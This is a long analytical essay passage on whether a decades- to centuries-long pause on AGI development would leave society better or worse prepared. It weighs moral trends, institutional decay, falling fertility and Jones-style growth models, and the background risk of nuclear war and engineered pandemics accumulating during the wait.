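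Meanwhile, factory farming has grown. Farmers killed fewer than 7 billion chickens in 1961 and now kill about 73 billion a year. This growth began in rich, liberal countries during the decades when people there were becoming less tolerant of cruelty. Pinker lists cruelty to animals among the kinds of violence that have declined, and he is right about bear-baiting and the beating of horses. But wealth also let people buy much more meat, even as it made them kinder to the animals they could see.

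How much this should count depends on how much a chicken matters. If a chicken's death has a thousandth of the weight of a human death, the yearly slaughter is equivalent to 73 million human deaths, about as many as in the Second World War. Somebody who gave it no weight would see two centuries of fairly steady moral progress. Either way, growing wealth did not stop people from building a huge new industry that a later generation may consider a terrible wrong.

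Atlantic slavery and factory farming both made money, and most of the people who benefited never had to see the suffering. Economic growth by itself changes neither of these things, so a richer society could build another industry of the same kind.

### Whether institutions decay with age

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) why a long period of stability might cause decline. Suppose a lobby's members earn 1% of a country's income. If they win a tariff or a licence that protects them, they keep all the gain but bear only 1% of the country's loss. They profit from such favours as long as the country loses less than a hundred dollars for every dollar they get. Everyone else loses too little individually to bother organising against them.

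Lobbies take a long time to form, and few disband. Olson therefore expected them to accumulate in a stable society, where they would slow new technology and make the rules ever more complicated. War or revolution can destroy them. He thought this helped explain why West Germany and Japan grew so fast after 1945 while Britain, which had not been invaded or occupied, grew slowly. He made an exception for very broad organisations, such as Sweden's national unions, because a group that contains a large part of the population suffers a large part of the damage it causes.

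Olson's mechanism is believable, but the evidence for it is mixed. Germany and Japan were also rebuilding from ruins and could copy American technology, which would have made them grow quickly anyway. Switzerland has been stable since 1848 and is one of the richest countries in the world. Britain weakened many of its own interest groups in the 1980s without first losing a war. Olson's theory is about modern democracies, so it applies directly to the countries that might pause AI, but it predicts sluggishness rather than collapse.

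A long pause would create interest groups. Companies that sold existing AI would be protected from competition by better systems, and thousands of inspectors would depend on the pause for their jobs. By Olson's logic, both groups would lobby to keep it after it had stopped being useful. Their lobbying would make the pause more likely to last a century, but governments would be less likely to end it at the right time and for good reasons.

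In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Marten Scheffer and colleagues tested whether more than 300 premodern states became more likely to end as they aged. They used survival analysis, a method doctors use to study how the risk of death changes with age. The risk that a state would end rose steeply over about its first two centuries and then levelled off. The states seem to have become more fragile as they grew older, and Scheffer and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including environmental damage, growing inequality and rulers who took too much from their subjects.

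Most countries today are young. The United Nations had 51 members when it began in 1945 and has 193 now, mainly because colonies became independent. If the premodern pattern still held, much of the world would spend a hundred-year pause in the period when the risk is rising. It may well not hold, because conquest was a normal way for a premodern state to end and has been rare since 1945. A premodern state could also end when one dynasty replaced another, while farmers and most officials carried on as before.

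For an AI treaty, the more relevant danger is a change of regime in one of the few countries that matter most. Of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, only the United States and Britain have kept the same system of government for the past hundred years. China and Russia have had revolutions or broken up, and France has gone through the Vichy regime and two new republics. Treaties can survive such changes, as when Russia took over the Soviet Union's arms-control obligations after its collapse in 1991. But during a century-long pause, at least one of the main parties would probably become a very different country.

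### A Cultural Revolution in the middle of a pause

The pessimist in the 2019 discussion doubted the optimist's claim that values follow wealth, because Russia and China adopted communism while extremely poor. The optimist replied that early twentieth-century Russia was rich compared with countries in earlier centuries, and that a few exceptions don't refute a general trend. The comparison with earlier centuries is somewhat weak, because almost every modern country is rich by that standard.

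The pessimist blamed competition to appear virtuous, in which sincere belief is the easiest way to look good. In this view, people compete harder when threats from abroad seem small and social media makes everyone more visible, and past some threshold the competition escalates uncontrollably. Which virtues win is largely a historical accident. The optimist said talk-radio hosts had been complaining about political correctness for decades, so recent events were less surprising than they seemed. The pessimist agreed that universities had long leaned left, but said the situation had been fairly stable until it suddenly changed very fast.

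China's Cultural Revolution gives both sides some support. It began in 1966 and, as the optimist would expect, it passed, ending soon after Mao died in 1976. Universities restored their entrance examination the next year, and in 1981 the Communist Party formally condemned it. But a society in chaos can still build the most dangerous technology of its time. China tested its first hydrogen bomb in June 1967, when Red Guards were still attacking officials and teachers.

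Whether it would also break an agreement probably depends on who comes to power. Germany walked out of international disarmament talks in October 1933, nine months after Hitler took office, and openly rejected the limits on its army in 1935. Iran stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty after its 1979 revolution, though inspectors later learned of its secret nuclear work. A breach of an AI agreement might do damage much faster. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a party that cheated could catch up within months. A ten-year upheaval would leave ample time for that, even if everyone later regretted it.

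The optimist advised relying on long-run trends and not worrying about particular scenarios until more is known about them. That is sensible for predicting what values will be like on average in 2126, but less useful for predicting whether a pause will hold through its worst years. Both the optimist and the pessimist doubted that humanity would ever deliberately hold off AGI for so long, but the pessimist thought it might be worth pushing for anyway because the more direct routes to an aligned AGI looked so unpromising. So someone who fears another Cultural Revolution could still support a long pause if the alternative seemed bad enough.

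### Looking back ten, a hundred and a thousand years

Over the past ten years, democracy has weakened and wars between states have become more common. If that continued through a ten-year pause, somewhat worse governments would be in charge when AGI development resumed. But most institutions change little in ten years. The average country's democracy score took thirteen years to fall by 10%. If the risk of a very large war is constant, as in Clauset's model, a war as deadly as the Second World War has only about a 5% chance of beginning in any given decade. For a pause this short, the harm from these trends would probably be smaller than the benefit of giving safety researchers more time.

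The past hundred years look much better. In 1926 European empires ruled most of Africa and much of Asia, and French women could not vote. The world today is freer and far richer, but the same hundred years included the Holocaust, Stalin's terror and the deadliest war in history. Clauset's model gives a 43% chance of another war that deadly within a hundred years. Society would probably be better in several ways after a hundred-year pause, but there is a good chance that something terrible would happen in the meantime, and the pause would have to last through it.

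The past thousand years show no steady trend. Slavery faded in England and then grew across the Atlantic before it was outlawed everywhere, and nearly all the gains in democracy came in the last 200 years. If the risk of war stayed constant, the next thousand years would almost certainly include one on the scale of the Second World War, and on the estimates above democracy has only about a one-in-five chance of remaining as common as it is now. The historical record therefore gives little support for waiting that long. Anyone who wants to do so needs a reason to think that a society able to keep such a pause would be very unlike earlier ones.

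## Whether growth and invention continue without AGI

Hanson suspects that moral and political gains come partly from rising wealth. If he is right, the case for waiting a century depends on economic growth lasting that long. Economists usually trace long-run growth to new ideas, and some worry that humans alone will not keep finding them fast enough.

### Why growth takes more and more researchers

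A farmer who already has a tractor gains little from a second one, but a better variety of wheat can raise the harvest on every farm at once. Any number of people can use the same idea, so average income depends on the total stock of ideas, which in turn depends on how many people are looking for new ones.

Those people have to work harder for each advance. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years for half a century. Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that this doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity, meaning the rate of improvement per researcher, has therefore fallen to about an eighteenth of what it was. Bloom and colleagues found declines in farming and medicine too, and Clancy reviews further evidence that points the same way in *Innovation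 gets (mostly) harder*. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity halves every 13 years. At that rate, the number of researchers has to double every 13 years to keep growth steady.

Part of this decline comes from measuring progress in percentages. The economist Thomas Philippon argued in *Additive Growth* (2022) that productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year, so the percentage shrinks as the total grows. If income rose every year by 1% of today's level, it would still double in a century, compared with growing 2.7 times at a steady 1%.

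Rich countries have also relied on sources of growth that will run out. In one estimate, Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who worked on the chip study, attributes about 1.7 percentage points of America's 2% annual growth since the 1950s to temporary sources, according to For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*. These include longer schooling and a rising share of workers in research. Neither can increase for ever, because people eventually have to leave school and some workers are needed in other jobs.

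### A shrinking population in Jones's model

In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Jones asks what happens if the number of people falls as well. The main equation of his model is:

growth rate of knowledge = α × N^λ ÷ A^β

N is the number of people and A is the stock of knowledge. The constant α sets the overall pace, and λ is below 1 if extra people partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 3, a typical value in the case studies, each time knowledge doubles, the next 1% of growth takes eight times as much effort.

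If the population keeps growing, the extra people can make up for ideas getting harder to find, and living standards rise forever. Jones calls this outcome the Expanding Cosmos. In the outcome he calls the Empty Planet, the population keeps shrinking, fewer people search for ideas that are harder to find, and living standards level off as humanity slowly dies out. If income growth starts at 1% a year and the population shrinks by 1% a year, income eventually levels off at 60–90% above today's. Even if ideas never got harder to find, income would level off at about 2.7 times today's because so few people would be left to look for them.

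Jones then lets families choose how many children to have. They have fewer than would be best for society, because they ignore the benefit that strangers would get from their children's ideas. The best policy would correct this and lead to the Expanding Cosmos, but only if society adopts it soon enough. After a long decline, a small population has a large stock of knowledge, and one more person adds very little to it, so even the best policy may let the population keep shrinking. A society that spent a very long pause assuming it could fix its birth rate later might therefore act too late.

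A falling population does less damage over a single century than the name "Empty Planet" suggests. The table uses the same equation, with β = 3, λ = 1 and growth that starts at 1% a year. "Research effort" means the number of people multiplied by how much each achieves.

| Research effort | Income after 100 years (today = 1) | Yearly growth by then |
|---|---|---|
| Falls 1% a year | 1.4 | 0.13% |
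| Stays constant | 1.6 | 0.25% |
| Doubles at once because of AI, then falls 1% a year | 1.7 | 0.15% |
| Doubles at once because of AI, then stays constant | 1.9 | 0.29% |
| Rises steadily to 8 times today's | 2.2 | 0.7% |
| Rises steadily to 20 times today's | 2.7 | 1% |

Most of the slowdown comes from ideas getting harder to find, which happens whether or not the population shrinks. Income doesn't fall in any of these cases because Jones assumes that people forget nothing. He notes that if knowledge decayed at a constant rate, a shrinking population would become steadily poorer. He also says that his results are not a forecast, and that AI might keep ideas coming with fewer people.

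### How soon the world's population might fall

The IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) reports that the average woman had five children in 1950 and has about 2.24 now. The latest United Nations projections, from 2024, show the world's population rising from 8.2 billion to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falling to 10.2 billion by 2100. The 2100 figure is 700 million lower than the UN had expected a decade earlier, according to Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024).

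The UN has repeatedly brought forward its projected date for the peak in world population. In 2019 it expected 10.9 billion people in 2100 and no peak before then, according to the data site Voronoi. Its 2022 projections put the peak in 2086, and its 2024 projections put it in 2084. The UN now gives an 80% chance of a peak this century, up from 30% a decade earlier, EcoWatch reported.

The peak may come even earlier. In recent data from 37 countries, births were 9.3% below what the UN had projected, according to *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026). In *Terra Incognita*, the economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056. If they are right, and the population then fell by 1% a year, it would be about 4.5 billion in 2126, roughly what it was in 1980, when there were plenty of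 people to invent things. But the population of 2126 would be much older, and the easier discoveries would already have been made.

Samir KC, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), has extended one set of population projections to 2300. His central case has about 4.2 billion people in 2300, and his other cases range from 1 billion to more than 15 billion, according to IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026). The central case implies a fall of about 0.4% a year after 2100, less than half the rate in Jones's example, so an Empty Planet is mainly a problem for pauses that last several centuries.

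### Why MacAskill and Hanson fear a long stall

William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that stagnation could be dangerous. He compares humanity to a climber without a rope on a sheer cliff, who will eventually tire and fall if they stop to rest, and will be safe only at the top. Similarly, a civilisation whose technology stalled might be able to destroy itself, for example with engineered pathogens, but not to protect itself. He also points out that if technology had stalled at its 1920s level, people would have had to keep burning fossil fuels or give up much of their standard of living.

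MacAskill thinks such a stall could last for centuries or longer. In principle, a single country with a growing population and a culture that favors innovation could end it. But if countries keep becoming more alike, they may all have small families and the same cautious institutions. He sees AGI as one of the main ways out, since machines could do the research that a shrinking population no longer could. A long pause would rule that out while it lasted.

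The danger of technological stagnation depends on when it begins. Stagnation would slow the development of new weapons along with everything else, so it would be most dangerous if it began just after a weapon became cheap and just before someone invented a defence against it. A ban on AGI also need not stop work on vaccines, air filtration or early warning of new diseases. MacAskill's argument is therefore stronger against stagnation in general than against a pause that holds back only one technology.

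Robin Hanson expects falling population to bring innovation almost to a halt, because a shrinking economy has fewer inventors and smaller markets for their inventions. If research effort falls by 1% a year forever, all future research will add up to only a hundred years' worth at today's level. He expects the population decline to end when small, insular groups with many children, such as the Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews, have grown enough to replace today's majority. There are about 400,000 Amish in North America, and their numbers have doubled roughly every 20 years. At that rate, they would reach a billion in about 225 years.

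Nobody knows whether such groups could grow so much without changing, since many of their children might leave or have smaller families. But if Hanson is right, the people alive at the end of a 300-year pause might share few of the values of those who began it, and might not want AGI.

### More children, more researchers or more machines

Fertility could recover without the Amish, but there is little sign of it. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, find that where women's lifetime number of births has fallen low, it has not recovered. Government payments can raise births in a given year by persuading couples to have children sooner, without much changing how many they eventually have. Singapore has set aside nearly S$7 billion for marriage and parenthood incentives this financial year, yet its fertility rate fell to 0.87 in 2025. *Anticipating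 Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) projects that fertility will rise slightly, on average, in the 44 countries and territories that had fewer than 1.5 births per woman in 2023, but that none will get back above 1.5 by 2038.

Poorer countries are a more promising source of researchers. South Korea has roughly 9,000 researchers per million people, while the world average is about 1,400. If every country reached South Korea's ratio and the population peaked near 10 billion, the world would have about eight times as many researchers as now. In the table, income after a century would then be 2.2 times today's and still growing at 0.7% a year. Jones has pointed to the missed talent in China and India, and among women whom barriers kept from becoming inventors. Women are still only about one in eight inventors on American patents.

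Poorer countries becoming as research-intensive as South Korea could sustain growth through a hundred-year pause, if they build good schools and universities in time. It would do much less for growth over a thousand-year pause, because each country can make that change only once.

Having fewer young people might even encourage innovation. In *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026) compared birth rates between 1950 and 2020 with economic growth twenty years later. Countries with lower birth rates had faster growth in output per working-age adult. They also had more patents for labour-saving technology, which suggests that firms automate when young workers are scarce. To test whether lower birth rates caused the faster growth, the researchers used differences in countries' losses during the Second World War. The effect seemed to come from a fall in the number of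 young people rather than in the total population.

Noahpinion objects that firms buy robots because they expect to sell what the robots make, and fewer people means fewer customers. A more basic problem is that comparing countries can't test Jones's theory. Japan can shrink and still use ideas from America and China, so its growth depends on the number of researchers worldwide rather than in Japan. If every country shrank together, borrowing ideas from abroad would no longer make up for having fewer researchers at home. Acemoglu and colleagues give good reason to doubt that an ageing country must become poor, but no one has yet seen what happens when the whole world ages and shrinks.

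### What the AI of 2026 could still do

The stagnation arguments mostly assume that people do the research, but a pause that began now would leave society with AI that already does a good deal of it. METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI, which is the most direct current evidence of how much AI contributes. In the model, if existing AI doubled the productivity of all research, it would more than offset a century of the population falling by 1% a year. Income would be 1.7 times today's, compared with 1.6 times for a constant population without AI.

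However, a one-off doubling of research productivity would not stop ideas from getting harder to find. It would offset about 13 years of the decline that Bloom and colleagues measured. To match a century of steady 1% growth with a constant number of people, existing AI would have to make research more than six times as productive.

AI research is also an unusually favourable case, because researchers can test a new training method on a computer within hours or days, whereas a new drug typically spends most of a decade in clinical trials. Suppose half the work in a field is reading, coding and analysis, and the other half is physical experiments. If AI makes the first half ten times faster but doesn't speed up the second, the whole field speeds up by a factor of only 1.8, and further progress on the first half could not take it above two. Economists call the slow steps weak links, and Jones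 and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future AI* that these links hold back the explosive growth some people expect from AI.

But today's AI could probably speed up research more than it has so far. American factories had electric motors in the 1890s but got the largest productivity gains in the 1920s, after their owners had rebuilt them around the new machines. Scientists with a century to rebuild laboratories around existing AI might automate many physical experiments too. AI could also add researchers without more births. If chips keep getting cheaper, a university in 2126 might run a million copies of a 2026 model where it now runs a hundred. Those copies would be no smarter than the original, so they would help most with problems that can be solved by long searches, and might not help at all with problems that need an insight the model is incapable of.

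### Banning better models or holding back computing too

How much growth and invention would continue depends on what governments ban. A narrow ban would stop companies from training more capable general-purpose models and leave everything else alone. Engineers could go on improving chips, and biologists could train specialised systems to design proteins. A broad ban would also limit chip production and outlaw much research on algorithms.

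The difference could be large, because computing has been one of the main sources of recent growth. The economists David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel estimated in 2013 that information technology had contributed about 0.6 percentage points of America's 1.6% annual productivity growth between 2004 and 2012. If a broad ban removed only half of that contribution, or 0.3 points a year, people would be about 26% poorer after a century than without the ban. A broad ban would also limit how many copies of existing AI anyone could run, just as the number of human researchers began to fall.

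The narrow ban is harder to sustain, because better chips and algorithms would keep making it cheaper to train a forbidden system. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose is closer to the broad ban. Governments could compromise by allowing better chips only in data centres that inspectors can monitor, or by designing chips that run existing models well but are bad at training new ones. Either would preserve some of the growth, but neither seems likely to work for a hundred years without frequent changes. A century-long pause would probably become broader and more expensive over time.

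### Whether a poorer society would be less ready

Slower growth would not by itself cause a shortage of alignment researchers. The world has more than 10 million researchers of all kinds, so even 10,000 people working on alignment would be about one in a thousand. A government that cared about the problem could greatly expand the field even while science as a whole was shrinking. Slow growth could even make the pause easier to enforce if it slowed the chip industry.

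The larger risk to readiness is political. In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), the economist Benjamin Friedman argued that people become more tolerant, generous and democratic when their living standards are rising, and that even rich societies can turn against outsiders when living standards stall. He suggested that people who feel better off than they used to be mind less about how others are doing. On this theory, a society twice as rich as today's but no longer growing might be worse at governing AGI than a poorer one that was still growing.

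Japan is an encouraging exception, showing that slow growth does not have to make a society bitter or incompetent. Its income per person has grown by less than 1% a year since the early 1990s, and its population has been falling for well over a decade, yet it is still peaceful, democratic and well governed. However, Japan has benefited from trading with a growing world, and its slow growth has lasted about thirty years, much less than a hundred.

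Even if invention stagnates, poorer countries can grow for decades by adopting technology that already exists. India's income per person is about an eighth of America's, after adjusting for prices. If nobody invented anything for a century and India only caught up with America's current income, Indians would become about eight times richer. If wealth makes people more tolerant and less inclined to gamble, much of the world could become readier for AGI without any new ideas. The two countries most likely to build AGI are the United States and China. The United States would gain least from catch-up growth because it is already at the technological frontier, but China's income per person is only about a third of America's, so it has much more room to grow.

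## How much other danger builds up during the wait

A richer and wiser society can build AGI in 2126 only if humanity gets that far. Critics of very long delays put the risk from other causes at one to three percentage points a decade, or roughly 0.1% to 0.3% a year. If the rate never changed, the chance of catastrophe would add up like this:

| Yearly risk | Over 30 years | Over 100 years | Over 200 years |
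|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 10% | 18% |
| 0.2% | 6% | 18% | 33% |
| 0.3% | 9% | 26% | 45% |

To get these figures, multiply the yearly chance of survival by itself once for each year, then subtract the result from 100%.

When the yearly risk is uncertain, using its average overstates the risk over a long period. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 0.39%. An average of 0.2% would imply an 86% chance of catastrophe over 1,000 years. The actual chance is about 54%, because humanity will probably survive if the lower rate is correct. Over 100 years the difference is small (17% instead of 18%).

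### Ord's estimates and his second thoughts

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord gave his best guesses for the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, meaning extinction or any other permanent loss of humanity's potential. He put the total at 1 in 6, with unaligned AI the largest part at 1 in 10. Without AI, about 7% remains, or 0.08% a year. Most of that comes from engineered pandemics and dangers nobody has foreseen, which he put at 1 in 30 each. He put nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each, and asteroids at 1 in 1,000,000.

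Natural disasters hardly matter on this timescale. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as writing that the alternative to making AGI go well was to "wait for the asteroid to hit". Heninger assumes Altman meant the asteroid to stand for every other danger. At Ord's rate, humanity would have to wait about 69 million years for even odds of a fatal asteroid. Good evidence also suggests that natural risks in general are low. Humans have been around for at least 200,000 years, and if nature had a 0.01% chance of wiping them out each year, the odds against lasting that long would be about 500 million to one.

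Ord gave no new numbers in 2024. He had rounded most of the old ones to the nearest factor of ten, and he thought none had changed by that much. But he thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because emissions were on a lower path than the worst projections and scientists had become more confident that extreme warming was unlikely. He thought nuclear risk had risen, and he saw no clear direction for pandemic risk.

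### What happened when experts and forecasters compared notes

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent forecasting record on short-term questions, mostly about politics and economics. Participants could earn money by persuading each other, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion neither group had moved the other much.

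Superforecasters and nuclear experts gave fairly similar odds of a catastrophic nuclear war. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100, and the median nuclear expert gave 8%. They differed more on extinction from nuclear weapons, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, which superforecasters put at 0.074% and nuclear experts at 0.55%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* suggests that they disagreed more about nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail, than about whether a war would happen. Some participants thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a nuclear winter, while others doubted that even a global nuclear war would.

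Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biology results, reports that biorisk experts gave a 1% chance of extinction from pathogens by 2100, about 80 times the superforecasters' 0.012%. But only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey, and the institute had found some of its experts through organisations that work on existential risk, whose members probably worry more than most. The organisers also kept this question out of the main tournament because they feared the discussion would produce dangerous ideas, so the two groups never debated it.

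The superforecasters also disagreed with Ord about which danger is worse. He thinks engineered pandemics are about thirty times as dangerous as nuclear war, while they thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. Rose Hadshar's comparison lists their estimate for extinction from engineered pathogens as 0.01%, and Ord's for existential catastrophe as 3.3%. Existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction, but that can hardly explain a more than 300-fold difference.

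*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a later and more detailed survey on nuclear war, asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. If those rates continued for a century, the total chance would be about 22% using the experts' median and 5% using the superforecasters'.

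### Extinction and catastrophes that people survive

These estimates cover very different events, and the case against waiting depends heavily on which events matter. The table puts the estimates on the same scale. It leaves out AI and assumes each rate stays constant.

| Estimate | What counts | Per year | Over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | Extinction | 0.001% | 0.1% |
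| Tournament experts (nuclear and biological only) | Extinction | 0.02% | 2% |
| Ord | Extinction or another permanent loss | 0.08% | 7% |
| Tournament superforecasters | More than 10% of humanity dies | 0.08% | 7% |
| Superforecasters surveyed by Williams and colleagues | 10 million nuclear deaths | 0.05% | 5% |
| Experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues | 10 million nuclear deaths | 0.25% | 22% |

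Suppose the risk from AGI is 20% today and only extinction matters. A century's wait then improves the odds if it brings the AGI risk below 19.9% on the superforecasters' figures, about 18% on the tournament experts', or about 14% on Ord's. On the superforecasters' figures, almost any useful preparation would justify the wait. But if 10 million nuclear deaths were as bad as the end of humanity, a century's wait would not be worth it at the nuclear experts' rate, even if it made AGI perfectly safe.

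Hardly anyone would accept that last comparison. Ten million people are about one in 800 of those now alive, and the Second World War killed several times as many. The Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's population, and European civilisation survived. The superforecasters' extinction figure, about one in 86,000 a year, is just low enough to justify waiting a thousand years for one extra percentage point of safety.

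Scott Alexander gives a 5% chance that people destroy themselves with nuclear weapons during a 30-year pause, which looks high. As a yearly rate, it is more than twenty times the extinction risk that the tournament's nuclear experts gave, and much closer to their estimate for a war that kills a tenth of humanity. So he either expects a nuclear war to be far deadlier than they do or counts some disasters that civilisation could survive.

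Survivable disasters are still a reason against a long pause, partly because a war that killed hundreds of millions of people might also end the agreement and its inspections. The survivors might then be worse at handling AGI than people today, though they would have a chance to recover.

### How weak the evidence is

Nobody has good evidence for any particular estimate of the yearly chance of nuclear war. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that record is compatible with a wide range of risks. If the yearly chance had been 0.1%, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for all 81 years would be 92%. At 0.3% it would be 78%, and at 1% it would be 44%. Forecasters in the tournament tried to learn more from near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis, but they had to guess how close each one had come to war.

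Past surveys don't settle the matter either. In 2005, 79 security experts gave a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the next ten years, according to Williams and colleagues. No attack happened, but that was the more likely outcome even if the 20% estimate was right.

Teams in the tournament most often put the historical rate of natural pandemics that kill more than 1% of humanity at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which would imply a 20–24% chance of one by 2100. Most forecasters then lowered their estimates because of vaccines, antibiotics and better general health. Forecasters have no such record for engineered pandemics. There have been a few uses of biological weapons, such as Japan's in China during the Second World War, but nothing close to a global attack.

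The tournament's results so far don't show whose judgement to trust. The outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions are now known, and experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. People who did well on those questions were about as worried about the long-run risks as people who did badly. Individual forecasters also did no better than the simple assumption that nothing would change.

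The wording of a question can affect estimates more than what the respondents know. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* cited an experiment from the tournament's report. Members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about six orders of magnitude lower when asked for odds, such as one in a million, than when asked for a percentage. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be smaller for people used to working with probabilities, which seems likely, but nobody had tested it on them.

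*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that his figures are only meant "to show the right order of magnitude". They may not be even that accurate, since thoughtful people's estimates of the yearly risk of extinction or something equally permanent differ by a factor of more than fifty. An argument for or against a century-long pause is therefore very weak if it depends on whether the yearly risk is 0.1% or 0.2%.

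### Which way the risks are moving in 2026

Nuclear risk is probably rising. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its main limits while the two countries negotiated a new agreement, but Donald Trump turned him down (Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026). Trump wants a deal that includes China, but China has less reason to accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000 (AP, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026).

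Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association notes that their countries, with Britain and France, have had a formal dialogue since 2010 that has produced no tangible results on disarmament. The summit would probably not have changed the forecasts of the experts in the 2024 survey. When researchers asked them how a summit between adversaries would affect their forecasts, the median response was no change.

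SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) describes governments relying more on nuclear weapons after decades of trying to reduce their role. The world had 12,187 warheads in January, according to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*. That is less than a fifth of the 1986 peak, but Ord expects stockpiles to grow. Growth could weaken one of his reasons for rating the extinction risk from nuclear war so low, which was that scientists knew of no way for existing arsenals to kill everyone.

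These trends matter most for a short pause. Stockpiles grew for decades and then fell by more than 80% in about forty years, so their direction in 2026 is a poor guide to 2090. Governments could also cut the risk. The median expert in the 2024 survey thought that six practical measures would together halve it, including a secure network that would let leaders talk during a crisis even after a cyberattack. At half the risk, the experts' 22% over a century would fall to about 12%. But they gave the network only a 15% chance of being adopted. A world able to hold a long pause might be more likely to adopt such measures, though mostly because it would have been more capable to begin with.

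Biological risk is harder to assess. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The biosecurity outlook* (2026) lists several new worries, including state weapons programmes, AI tools for biological design, and "mirror life". Mirror life would be bacteria or other organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Nobody has made any, but if someone did, immune systems might fail to recognise it, and it could spread through the natural world as well as through people.

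Defences have also improved. During the Covid pandemic, researchers produced several vaccines within a year, when experts had expected it to take at least two. Ord is most excited about sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, which could reveal an unknown pathogen in waste water or airport air before anyone feels ill, and about cleaning indoor air with filters and ultraviolet light. These methods work against new diseases as well as old ones, require little effort from the public, don't help attackers, and don't depend on AGI. Over a century-long pause, a society could install them in every school and office, and biological risk might then fall. However, Ord was disappointed by how little Britain and the United States spent after Covid on preparing for the next pandemic.

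The number of people able to make a dangerous pathogen may matter most. Very few people want to kill on a huge scale, but the chance that one of them can do it rises as more people gain the skills. Suppose, as an invented example, that one in ten million capable people attempts it and succeeds each year. The yearly risk would be 0.01% with 1,000 capable people and about 1% with 100,000, which adds up to about 63% over a century.

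Existing AI raises that number because it can explain technical material to people who lack training. Companies can build refusals into the models they run on their own computers, but anyone with a copy of an openly released model can try to remove its refusals. A pause would not recall those copies, and cheaper hardware would let more people run them. The pause would stop the next general-purpose model from giving more help, but if it were a narrow ban that allowed specialised biological systems, the risks from those systems would keep growing.

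AI affects cyber risk in a similar way, since a model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. Defenders might gain from a long pause, because they could spend decades fixing old code with the same models the attackers have. A cyberattack alone would be unlikely to end civilisation. The greater danger is that one would disable a warning system or cut leaders off from each other during a nuclear crisis.

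### Whether superintelligence would end the danger or add to it

Many people who oppose a long wait argue that aligned superintelligence would remove most of these risks. It might, for example, design a vaccine within days of an outbreak, or find peace treaty terms that diplomats had missed and reliable ways to verify compliance. If so, each year of delay leaves people exposed to these risks unnecessarily. The claim is plausible for pandemics, where the obstacles are largely technical, but less convincing for nuclear war. Governments already know how to reduce their arsenals and mostly choose not to, and rival governments might remain hostile even if each had an obedient superintelligence.

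More advanced AI could also make the world more dangerous before making it safer. A model somewhat better than today's might help an amateur make a pathogen well before any model could protect everyone from it. A government that expected its rival to reach superintelligence first might attack while it still could. Heninger doubts that anyone knows whether stronger AI would help or harm biosecurity overall, and argues in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that someone who thinks AI is more dangerous than synthetic biology shouldn't speed up AI for the sake of biosecurity.

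Even a dangerous period on the way to superintelligence might carry less total risk than a long wait. Suppose the background risk is 0.1% a year. If it triples for the ten years it takes to build a superintelligence that then removes it, the total is about 3%, compared with nearly 10% over a 100-year pause at the normal rate. The tripled risk would have to last about 33 years to equal the risk of that pause. This calculation leaves out the risk that the superintelligence is misaligned, which is the main reason to pause.

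A pause would only postpone the dangerous period when AI can help attackers but cannot yet stop them. Whoever resumed AGI development in 2126 would still have to go through it. That danger is therefore a reason to wait only if the later society would get through the period more safely, perhaps because it had clean air in its buildings and fewer missiles on alert.

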